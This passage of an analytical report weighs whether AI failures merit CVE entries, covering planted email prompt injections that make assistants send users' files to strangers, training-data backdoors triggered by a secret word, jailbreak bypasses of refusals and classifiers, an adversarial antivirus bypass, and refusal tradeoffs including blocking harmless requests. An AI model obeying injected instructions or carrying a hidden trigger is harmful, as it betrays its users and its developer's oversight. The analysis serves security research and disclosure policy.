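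Assigners have accepted similar cases, including EchoLeak and CVE-2024-3303. The latter appears in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page of a public vulnerability database. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a ticket describing a fault or task) from GitLab, a software development platform. The entry covers a range of GitLab versions and does not name a language model as the affected product.

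Rule 4.2.14 helps explain that choice, but the assigner has to interpret it by deciding whether there is a secure way to use a language model to read email. One could say yes, because a careful developer can make the assistant ask the user before it sends files to anyone outside, or give it no means of sending them. Each assistant without such protection would then have its own entry. If "secure" means that the model itself must reliably ignore instructions in emails, the answer is closer to no, since even the models that IBM's researchers trained to do this still obeyed some planted instructions. All the assistants would then share one entry. An assigner who is unsure should give them separate entries.

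The type of weakness is also unsettled. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the standard catalogue of weakness types, attributes the type recorded for GitLab to applications that do not distinguish between trusted and untrusted input. It also says that indirect prompt injection, where the instruction comes from a third party's text, may have a different root cause. This affects how assigners classify the planted instruction but has little bearing on whether it deserves an entry.

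### The secret word

Under rule 4.1.8, an assigner may count a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to make it malicious. The rule's examples include backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. The secret word fits reasonably well, though the assigner has to read "modified" broadly because the poisoner changed the training data, not the finished product. That reading seems fair, since tampering with a supplier's materials is a typical way to compromise a supply chain.

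Rule 4.1.2 raises a less obvious difficulty, because the special word gives the poisoner only what the other user got with a plain request. If writing a phishing email on request has no security impact, it is odd to say that writing the same email has a security impact because the user typed a special word first.

The best answer is that the poisoner has gained a privilege in somebody else's system. The model refuses other users, and the developer never agreed to the exception. This can count as an increase in an attacker's access, and the tampering also damages the model's integrity. The argument does treat refusal as a kind of access limit. But it rests only on the assumption that an outsider may not secretly decide who is exempt, which is much weaker than assuming that every content policy is a security policy.

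A model built from the start as a tool for criminals would fall under rule 4.1.7 instead, if a file of weights counts as code. Whether it does is debatable, since weights do nothing until a program runs them. Assigners also must not give numbers to vulnerabilities created deliberately for education or research, so a laboratory's demonstration of the secret word would get no entry. But if a poisoned model were in public use, people who had downloaded it could learn from an entry which version to stop using. The rules recommend an entry when people other than the supplier need to act.

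The documented switch is easier to classify because, under Rule 4.1.3.5, assigners should not count well-documented changes to the default settings by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. No rule fits the rigged chatbot as clearly. Its builder is both the supplier and the culprit, and nobody altered the chatbot after its release. One could argue that false labels damage the integrity of the users' results, but only by appealing to an implicit policy that the builder never accepted.

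### NVIDIA's case against entries for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA would avoid many of these difficulties by keeping almost all models off the list. Its blog post of September 2025, *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, describes a model as a file of numbers that a software framework loads and an application makes available to users. The company divides proposed entries for models into three groups. Some concern bugs in the surrounding software, and NVIDIA would assign these entries to that software instead. Others concern tampered weights or data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain security. The rest concern statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or yielding to adversarial prompts, which NVIDIA regards as a property of models in general that application designers have to allow for.

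Its main comparison is with SQL injection. Many websites store information in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, an attacker can type fragments of SQL and extract private data, one bit at a time in the "blind" version. The database has worked as designed, and the fault lies in the application that failed to clean the input. NVIDIA argues that a model attacked through its prompt is likewise performing inference, or computing an output from an input, and that the application has failed to control access or detect the malicious query.

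NVIDIA then proposes two tests. The first is whether the model failed to perform inference as intended and that failure breached a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to this model, so that a registry number would help users find and fix it. The company says the answer to both is no in almost all cases. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning that implants a reproducible backdoor in a particular weights file, though even then it often prefers supply-chain checks.

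NVIDIA has a stake in the outcome, but its argument still deserves an answer on its merits. The company sells hardware for running models and releases its own models, so a rule against model entries would spare it some unwelcome ones. It also supplies frameworks, though, which would get more entries under its proposal.

The SQL comparison works well for an assistant that has more access than it needs. But a programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. NVIDIA says applications should detect malicious queries instead, but that kind of technique is inherently imperfect according to rule 4.1.6.

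The question about the model's intended function has a more serious problem. If that function is just to compute outputs from the weights, a poisoned model still performs it, and NVIDIA has no reason to make an exception for poisoning. If the function is to behave as the developer intended, the poisoned model has failed, but so has a model whose refusal a user has bypassed. NVIDIA could reply that only the poisoning violates a security property. That reply depends on whether a content policy is a security policy, which NVIDIA's argument does not address. Its paraphrase of the CVE definition mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability but leaves out the policy clause.

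Common sense supports the question about uniqueness more than the rules do. An entry stating that all language models can be tricked would not help anyone choose a safer one. But rule 4.2.14 provides for a single entry when there is no secure way to use a function, and the rules cite an existing entry for a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as computers grew faster. NVIDIA also says that CVE entries are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning them whether or not a fix is available.

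Rule 4.2.3 would forbid an assigner to reject a report merely because the product is a model. NVIDIA's reasons mostly concern where the fault lies, so the rule does not refute them. Rule 4.4.3 is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's position, because the CVE Program recommends assigning a number in doubtful cases so that people can identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, while NVIDIA worries that doubtful entries add noise.

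Official opinion has also varied. In August 2023 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that AI engineers must adopt vulnerability identifiers like CVE numbers, since AI is software, which could mean CVE numbers themselves or a similar scheme. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that its AI working group presented a draft guide to assigning numbers and emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models. The group agrees with NVIDIA about the usual case, but by saying "most" it allows for entries against a model itself.

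### The Cylance bypass

A fault in learned behaviour can be hard to classify, as a 2019 case shows. Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and harmless. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that the network relied too heavily on certain strings of text. If an attacker appended these strings to a known malicious program, the software would probably accept it. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85 per cent for the malicious files tested, compared with 50 per cent in Cylance's own tests.

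Cylance called the problem a vulnerability and distributed a patch within three days. It added controls against tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop the known strings from working but thought attackers could almost certainly still bypass the model by manipulating the remaining features. It saw the flaw as an example of a common weakness in machine learning, for which it expected no easy solution.

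CERT/CC published a vulnerability note but entered "None" under "CVE IDs". Even the flaw's impact was uncertain. CISA warned in the emailed version of *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) that a remote attacker could take control of an affected system. In the archived web version, CISA mentions only that an attacker could bypass detection.

The note gives no reason for the missing number, so the case is weak evidence about what the list ought to contain. It does not fit NVIDIA's argument especially well, because Cylance sold a complete product, and NVIDIA's approach would allow an entry for that. There would be a good case for an entry under today's rules. Rule 4.1.6 counts against it, since virus detection is inherently imperfect. But the technique may have been fundamentally ineffective, because a trick that takes almost no skill defeats the scanner for most malicious files, and reliance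 on particular strings looks like a specific fault in one implementation. Cylance's own use of the word "vulnerability" also supports an entry, because other assigners should accept a supplier's finding. If doubt remained, rule 4.4.3 would favour an entry.

Assigners have also differed in how they treat conventional antivirus bypasses, which don't involve learned behaviour. GCVE (2012) lists CVE-2012-1453, a flaw in how more than a dozen products read a type of archive file, which let attackers hide malicious software from them. In March 2026, CERT/CC withdrew a note about malformed ZIP files that scanners could not read (*Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"*, 2026). Ordinary unzipping tools could not open the files either, so an attacker would already need a special program on the victim's computer. CERT/CC concluded that the method did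 not meaningfully violate any implicit or explicit security boundary.

A problem involving machine learning could already get a registry entry in 2019. Cattell and colleagues describe CVE-2019-20634, for an email filter made by Proofpoint, as the first entry for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. Outsiders could collect the filter's scores for many emails, train a copy of the model and use the copy to look for ways past the filter. The fix was to reveal less information, which is the kind of application repair NVIDIA has in mind.

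Spring and Householder, who wrote the Cylance note, later considered what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and models received CVE numbers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), they concluded that the numbers might help academic researchers, who know these flaws well, communicate with the people who run the affected systems. This would be useful even without a quick fix. An organisation that had read about the Cylance flaw, for example, could add a second layer of scanning, as CERT/CC advised.

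### Flaws triggered by a model and flaws in AI software

Many entries that seem to concern AI have nothing to do with what a model produces. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of vulnerability. An "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability is a software vulnerability that a language model's action triggers. An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability is in software that includes a language model, but an attacker can exploit it without any action by the model.

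CVE-2024-11394 is an ecosystem flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models. Loading a specially prepared model file can make the library execute an attacker's code, even if the model never generates any output. CVE-2023-29374 is an in-the-loop flaw in an arithmetic tool from the software library LangChain. An attacker's input leads the model to write malicious code, which the tool then runs.

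The researchers recognise three ways for a model to take part. It can generate code or database queries that other software executes, choose a tool and how to use it, or produce text that another program displays or processes unsafely. To decide whether a model was necessary, five security researchers traced the path from the attacker's input to the harmful operation. They found 41 in-the-loop flaws and 75 ecosystem flaws among the records they examined. An earlier classification, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), used the categories "non-AI", "AI supply chain" and "adversarial AI".

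Ma and colleagues' distinction clarifies what NVIDIA gets right. In the LangChain example, the model does what the attacker asked, and the dangerous mistake is running its output without adequate checks, which a developer can fix without retraining the model. The planted instruction is the same kind of case, because the assistant acts on the user's files at a stranger's instruction. The plain request is different, because no second piece of software mishandles the email. The secret word fits neither category well, because the fault is in the weights and the harmful output may never reach another program.

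The collection cannot show whether faults of that last kind should have entries. Ma and colleagues started from open-source components and searched three existing vulnerability databases for records about them. Such a search would seldom find a hosted chatbot's behaviour or a report that every assigner had turned down.

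## Misuse: harmful requests carried out with and without a refusal to get past

If someone loses money to a phishing email that a chatbot wrote on request, that person has been wronged, even though the email will probably never get a registry number. This wrong is usually called misuse. It has three conditions: the person giving the instruction is entitled to use the system, the function they use works as its makers built it, and the harm falls on others.

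A blackmailer who types a threatening letter in a word processor meets all three conditions. The blackmailer has a licensed copy, the program puts the words on the page, and the recipient suffers. Nobody would report the letter to the software company as a defect. A plain harmful request to a chatbot looks much the same, but each condition must be applied with some care.

Entitlement to use ChatGPT has to mean a right of access, which a customer keeps until OpenAI withdraws it, even if they break its usage policies by running a scam. If breaking those policies ended the entitlement, every harmful use would be unauthorised, and the word "misuse" would have nothing left to describe. Someone who logs in with a stolen password lacks the right of access and has violated a security policy before typing anything. If they then ask for a phishing email, that is a second, separate wrong.

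A chatbot has two relevant functions, writing what users ask for and declining some requests, so it is harder to say whether its function works than it is for a word processor, which has only one. Some photocopiers similarly refuse to copy banknotes. If one copies a banknote anyway, its copying mechanism works, its banknote detector has failed, and whoever spends the copy is passing forged money. The condition that the function works makes most sense if it applies to the function the user draws on. The plain request is then misuse whether or not the model should have refused, and any departure from the specification is a separate finding about the same event. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists malicious use and malfunction as separate categories of risk, taken from an expert consensus report. A phishing email that the developer wanted the model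 to refuse to write belongs in both. The case of a poisoner who types the secret word is different, because the poisoner uses an exception that the developer never built.

The last condition excludes users who harm only themselves, for example by asking for a dangerous diet and following it. That may be a serious safety problem, but it isn't misuse in this sense. The condition should also exclude harm that reaches others through a breach of the system's own protections, which is an ordinary security matter, as when a customer uses a chatbot to read other customers' conversations.

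Unlike a word processor, a chatbot composes the text, so it gives more help to a fraudster who writes badly or doesn't know the victim's language. This affects how much effort a company should put into prevention, but the fraudster is still the one misusing the tool.

### Harm that the text does not show

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a model usually cannot recognise misuse from what it reads and writes. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due and ask them to click a link to complete some step. Colleagues send each other such messages all the time. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never processes. To avoid writing any phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails, including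 a great deal of honest marketing.

They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that refused every request for a false statement would still be useful to propagandists, who could have it summarise true news stories accurately and then add misleading context themselves. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false material did.

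Better training cannot make a model refuse a fraudster and help an honest user when both send exactly the same text. The model has only the text to go on, so it refuses both with the same probability. Training can raise or lower that probability, but whatever share of fraudsters the model refuses, it turns away the same share of honest users. Telling the two groups apart takes information from outside the text, such as who the user is or where a link in the text leads.

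Whether refusal is worthwhile then depends on what each group stands to lose. Let m be the share of people sending the text who have bad aims, H the harm that a refusal prevents for each of them, and B the benefit that it denies to each honest sender. Refusing does more good than harm if

mH > (1 − m)B

If one in a thousand people who ask for an email in a bank's style is a fraudster, the model should refuse only if the harm of helping a fraudster (H) is more than 999 times the benefit of helping an honest user (B). For most emails, the harm won't be that large.

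The inequality also shows where the argument does not apply. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. B is zero for these images, so the model should refuse however few of those asking mean to distribute them. They also make an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate pictures made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. Many developers refuse all nudity anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a worthwhile tradeoff because refusing nudes harms honest users much less than refusing emails would.

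Anthropic has drawn up a longer list of outputs that are dangerous to give to almost anyone. In July 2026 it described the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against use in cyberattacks. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block some of them. The company wants them to block all requests for ransomware, for software that destroys data and for sabotage of power or water supplies, because attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. It concedes that every security skill has some defensive use and that defenders regularly practise some of the activities on its list. In the inequality, B is above zero but mH is much larger.

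Anthropic treats a further group of activities differently, including penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with the client's permission. It says the difference between the legitimate case and the harmful one is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and so accepts that the text of a request is not enough to distinguish them. Fable's classifiers will block these requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, which will involve finding out more about the user.

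The scheme classifies phishing by its use, so the same paragraph about an overdue invoice could fall into any of three categories. The classifiers should block phishing that delivers malicious software. Fraud without malicious software is outside their scope, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics the scheme leaves out. Security awareness training counts as benign.

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and the original essay already implies it by making exceptions. The remaining disagreement is about how many exceptions there are.

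Models may be able to recognize misuse in more cases now than in 2024. The essay describes a model that writes a text for a person who does everything else, but an assistant that also builds the false bank page, sends the messages and collects the passwords has most of the incriminating context. A careful fraudster can still keep the revealing parts from the assistant, so the added context mainly helps against careless ones.

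A user's conduct is better evidence of misuse than a single query. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a company to detect misuse better by reviewing an account after hundreds of queries than by judging each query as it arrives. An actual attack that used the model's output can also help prove what the user intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the output is used to cause harm, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links to protect against phishing.

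### Misuse among NIST's types of attack

The main official classification of attacks on machine learning covers misuse, though more narrowly than the name suggests. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, sorts attacks on generative systems by the attacker's aim. Three of the aims are traditional in computer security, and NIST adds a fourth, misuse enablement, as especially relevant to generative models.

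| Aim | What the attacker seeks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To disrupt other people's access to the system | Flooding a chatbot with requests that take very long to process |
| Integrity violation | To make the system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants | A web page that makes an assistant give its user a false summary |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information without authorization | The planted instruction |
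| Misuse enablement | To get round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use | The evaded refusal |

In the first three rows, someone loses access to the system, gets an incorrect result or has a secret exposed. In the last row, the system's owner loses control over its output, and any other victim is outside the system. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's primary user tries to bypass restrictions on the model's outputs.

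The plain request does not belong in the table. The user did not get past any safeguard, so no attack took place by NIST's definition, even if someone later uses the email to empty a bank account. The category covers getting past a safeguard, not the harmful use that follows.

A user can also get past a safeguard without any harmful use. Suppose a genuine security trainer, annoyed by a mistaken refusal, deliberately looks for wording that the model will accept. She would arguably count as an attacker, because the definition depends on intent to get around the restriction, not on what the person does with the result. NIST's stated reason is that the methods for defeating restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of harm, so it can classify them without deciding which uses are bad. Each company still makes that decision when it chooses its restrictions.

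The secret word also belongs partly in the last row, because NIST counts such a word as a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful requests.

### What a compliance rate measures

Researchers estimate how well a model's refusals work by giving it a list of harmful requests and counting how many it carries out. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that the resulting percentage means little without a full account of the test. They describe each result by five items:

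⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

M is the model, A is the method of attack, D is any added defence, S is the sample of requests, and J is the judge, usually another program, that labels the outputs. The compliance rate is the share of requests in S whose outputs J labels harmful. The test repeats the case of a plain request many times if A is empty, and the case of an evaded refusal if A contains a method of getting past refusals.

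The researchers ran 100 harmful requests on 11 models, using 20 attack methods or none, and nine added defences or none. Three automated judges labelled the results. One looked for the typical opening of a refusal, while another assessed the meaning of the answer. A low rate of harmful outputs sometimes reflected a model's inability to carry out the request in its altered form. Some defences turned safe outputs into harmful ones. Identical outputs also received different labels when the researchers changed the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge.

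Sample size matters as well. If a model refuses all 100 requests, it might seem to refuse everything of that kind. But a model that complies with a share p of such requests would still refuse 100 independent ones in a row with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that complies with about 3 per cent of harmful requests has a 5 per cent chance of refusing all 100 requests in a test. A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would give 30,000 harmful answers.

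In *Refuse without Refusal*, the older Mistral model carried out about 70 per cent of a set of harmful requests without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The rate measures how much of a chosen list a safeguard covers. It isn't a rate of misuse, because the researchers who sent the requests meant no harm and the judge assessed only text.

A compliance rate for harmful requests doesn't measure how well a model does harmless tasks. A model that refused every message would score zero, the best possible result. Hong and colleagues therefore tested harmless tasks separately and found that defences could make the models worse at them.

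Other evidence comes from deliberate attempts to get past refusals. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found it possible to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, though safeguards had improved and protection varied between companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Determined people can therefore get past refusals, but a model with such a gap may still refuse nearly everything that ordinary fraudsters ask for.

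### Whether an evaded refusal exploits a vulnerability

Some users get past a model's refusal with a jailbreak, a method of defeating the safeguards that keep certain outputs from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard a jailbreak as a flaw in the product. Once someone finds one, others can use it until the developer fixes the flaw, which the developer usually can do after hearing of it. Software vulnerabilities follow the same pattern, so they want jailbreaks to be disclosed through the same procedure. They point to reports of Russian cybercriminals using jailbreaks and of the terrorist group Boko Haram training its members to use them.

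British officials took a similar position in *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies compared the rewards that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for reported bypasses with the way disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

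One can object that the user has obtained little. The user was allowed to enter prompts and, as with the plain request, got an email without harming the system or anyone it serves. A burglar who lies to a locksmith to get a lesson in opening locks has deceived the locksmith without breaking into his shop.

A measure that protects outsiders can still be a security control. A laboratory that stores dangerous bacteria locks them up mainly to protect the public, and a thief who opens the lock has defeated a security control even though the people at risk are elsewhere. But the thief also gets something the laboratory had kept from him. A user who evades a refusal may or may not gain anything comparable, and a phishing email, for example, is only a small gain.

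The claim that the user gains no access is weakest when a company gives different people different versions of one model. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in defensive security work. A member of the public who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have abilities that the company reserved for those partners, which is unauthorised access in a fairly ordinary sense. The claim is more convincing for a chatbot that refuses to write phishing emails for anyone.

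A formal definition does less to settle the dispute than one might hope. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, say that a language model has a vulnerability when an attacker who controls part of the text it reads can manipulate its output. They count getting past a content policy among the possible aims, and they allow the attacker to be the direct user. Let C be the text the model would normally read, C′ the same text with the attack inserted, and m(C) the model's output for C. The attacker exploits a vulnerability if

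m(C′) ≠ m(C)

But any useful instruction changes the output. A user who adds "in French, please" also satisfies the inequality, so whether an instruction is an attack depends on who counts as an attacker, and whether a direct user counts is the point in dispute. The researchers recognise part of this difficulty when they observe that the boundary between intended and hostile instructions depends on context, and they describe such weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs".

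The difficulty of eliminating jailbreaks also does little to settle how to classify them, because a weakness that nobody can repair is still a weakness. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that complete resistance is probably impossible for any model and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Ease of repair is a good reason for or against setting up a reporting scheme, but it doesn't determine whether a weakness exists. The CVE rule on inherently imperfect detection is a separate obstacle to a registry entry.

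### Deceiving a safeguard and defeating it

A single event can be both a safeguard failure, because of what the user did to the system, and an act of misuse, because of what the user did to other people. On this view, an investigator can use both labels, and both remedies apply. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the company closes the account or calls the police.

This is the most convincing account of the evaded refusal, but it needs a qualification, because a new wording can succeed for two different reasons. The first is that the model gave the right answer to a false story. For example, the user may have said that the email was a sample for a staff training course, and the developer wants the model to help people who run such courses. An honest trainer could have sent the identical text, and the algebra above shows that no refusal rule based on the text could have told the two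 users apart. OpenAI takes this view of the thief who poses as a shopkeeper. The case is misuse, because the user has lied and will go on to commit fraud, but the refusal has no defect for the developer to repair. The developer can only check who users are or refuse the honest trainer as well.

The new wording may instead leave the fraud just as obvious to a human reader but stop the model from recognising it. The safeguard has then missed a request that the developer wouldn't want the model to answer for anyone, and the fault can reasonably be called a "vulnerability", at least in the loose sense that researchers use. The useful test is whether the developer would have wanted the model to answer an honest person who sent exactly the same words.

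The test depends on knowing the developer's policy, and companies sometimes block requests they don't object to. Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If a user bypasses a classifier but only gets content within this margin, which the company doesn't consider dangerous, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak.

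Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The American government responded on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release, with an order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

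Opinions differed on how serious the bypass was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that the bypass apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks, and that the order to suspend access came after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company had seen concerned a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried could also reproduce the code. The two accounts are compatible, since information can be useful to an attacker and easy to find elsewhere. However, Anthropic was defending its own product and losing business because of the order.

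However severe it was, the episode involved a bypass but no misuse, because the researchers reported what they had found and did not use it against anyone. When a model carries out a plain harmful request, there is misuse but no bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

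### Content available elsewhere, and models with no safeguards

If another chatbot will write the same phishing email without refusing, a fraudster gains very little by getting past a refusal. In terms of the inequality, H is close to zero, because a refusal would only have sent the fraudster elsewhere. This makes the safeguard worth less, but the act is no less a case of misuse, because a recipient who believes the email loses just as much money.

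Anthropic has built this reasoning into a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same model behaviour scores zero today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

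One weakness of the procedure is that scoring stops if a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, so the other three factors do not count. A careful researcher has good reason to choose a harmless demonstration, such as one on an old, well-known flaw, but the same method might also work on new flaws. Anthropic can raise a score at its discretion, which may catch such cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but warn that companies have an incentive to understate severity when they grade reports about their own models.

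How much risk a newly released model adds beyond existing technology also depends on the type of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped develop a method for judging this added risk. For models that anyone can download, the method showed little added risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial added risk from intimate images made without consent. Those findings date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become much better at finding software flaws.

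Some models have no safeguards, so every harmful request to them is a plain request with no refusal to get past, and NIST's category of misuse enablement doesn't apply. A company could eliminate jailbreaks by removing its model's safeguards, but this wouldn't make the model safer. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a company with many reports may have tried harder to make its model refuse harmful requests.

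Using a model for fraud is misuse even if the model has no refusal to get past. How strongly one should object to releasing such a model depends on what it can do. The objection is fairly weak for phishing emails, because an email scanner can block a dangerous link regardless of who or what wrote the message.

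## Prompt injection: obeying an instruction from the wrong party

In prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the person seeking the harmful output, as in misuse. For example, a user asks an assistant to go through the inbox and list what needs attention. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to send certain files to an outside address. The model follows this instruction instead of reporting it, and commands the email tool to send the files. The application executes the command with the user's permissions, and the stranger receives the files.

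The assistant follows the stranger's instruction against the user's intent, although the user may still get a good summary of the inbox. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, call such attacks task-preserving. In one of their examples, a user wants a report sent to a supervisor, and the attacker gets the assistant to send it to the attacker as well. The user did not intend that, but someone who checks only whether the supervisor got the report will notice nothing wrong.

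### Three definitions

Researchers call this prompt injection "indirect" because the attacker never uses the assistant. They agree that this example belongs to the category but define the category differently.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) considers applications that join data to a prompt that sets the task. It defines a prompt injection as "any input that causes the language model to deviate" from that prompt.

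In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) label each segment of the input as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest version, they trust only the system prompt and the user's prompt. They treat every instruction in an untrusted segment as malicious, and an attack succeeds if the model follows one.

Bazinska and colleagues give the third definition, a broad one for any vulnerability in a language model. It requires only that an attacker have partial control of the text, so it covers more than planted text.

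The definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Deviation from the task | Instruction from untrusted data | Attacker with partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets the assistant to send files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer gets a company's chatbot to reveal a confidential pricing method | Yes, read literally | No | Yes |
| A buyer misstates the refund policy, and the assistant pays too much | No | No | Yes |
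| A teacher's email contains directions for handing in homework, and an assistant that should only summarise it hands the homework in | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
| A user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that a friend has emailed | No | Yes, unless the user marks the email as trusted | No |

The customer's attack is often called direct prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), the source of the pricing example, distinguishes it from a jailbreak, which is a request for something the model should give to nobody. The operator forbids customers to learn the pricing method, but an internal auditor might properly ask for it. Jacob and colleagues probably don't mean to include the customer's attack, since they introduce prompt injection as an attack through third-party data.

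It seems better to treat the customer's attack separately from the planted instruction. The customer is a principal who asks for too much and harms the operator, whereas the stranger who planted the instruction is not a principal and harms the user. Keeping outside text away from the assistant's tools would stop the stranger but not the customer.

The false refund policy is harder to rule out as prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information because it leaves the model's task unchanged, and Kang and colleagues have no instruction to trace. But the buyer could have got the same money by writing "issue the larger refund", and it would be odd if whether this was an attack depended on whether the buyer wrote a statement or an instruction.

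### Authority over a decision

Outside text is also full of instructions that an assistant ought to follow. If a user wants help cooking from a website's recipe, the oven temperature is an instruction from a stranger. Siu and colleagues therefore set two conditions for an indirect prompt injection. Let x be the text that led the model to take action a, L(x) the sources of that text, and S_auth the set of authenticated sources. Let H(a) be 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not. An injection has occurred if

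s ∉ S_auth for some s ∈ L(x), and H(a) = 0

An instruction is an injection if following it does not serve the model's task. When the task is summarising emails, an instruction to email customer data to an outsider is an injection, but an instruction to set the oven is not an injection when the task is cooking.

This formula conflicts with one of their own examples. A user asks an assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling it to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues regard this as a security violation because only the user may choose the card. But they also grant that the payment serves the task, so H(a) equals 1 and, by the formula, no injection took place. The action even passes their overall test of security, which accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task.

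A recipe's author may decide the oven temperature but not the means of payment, so a source's authority has to be judged one decision at a time. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) bases its definition of injection on this point. The paper counts outside text as an injection if its author uses it to influence a decision that the author has no authority to make, even if the text contains no instruction.

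In the paper's main example, an assistant settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim to $1,074.99. The buyer can present this claim as a command, an invented policy, a warning about what will happen otherwise, or a plain statement of the authorised amount. All of these are injections because the buyer has no authority to decide the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

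The researchers tested five language models on 90 cases of this kind. A defence that detects and removes injected text reduced the success rate of attacks that simply stated the attacker's goal to 2.4 per cent, but attacks that misrepresented the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time. Another defence, which restricts the tools an assistant may use and how it may use them, only lowered the success rate from 17.0 per cent to 15.4 per cent, because the assistant needed the refund tool anyway and the attacker changed only the amount. A definition limited to instructions would exclude such attacks and make both defences look more effective than they are.

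Authority is harder to judge than the presence of an instruction. In each test case, the user's request settled the disputed decision or named the record that did. Most office workers give their assistants less guidance than this. Even so, two reviewers of the 111 draft cases agreed only 84.7 per cent of the time on whether a case met this condition, compared with 92.8 per cent on whether the attacker controlled the text and 98.2 per cent on whether accepting it would cause the specified harm.

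### The confused deputy

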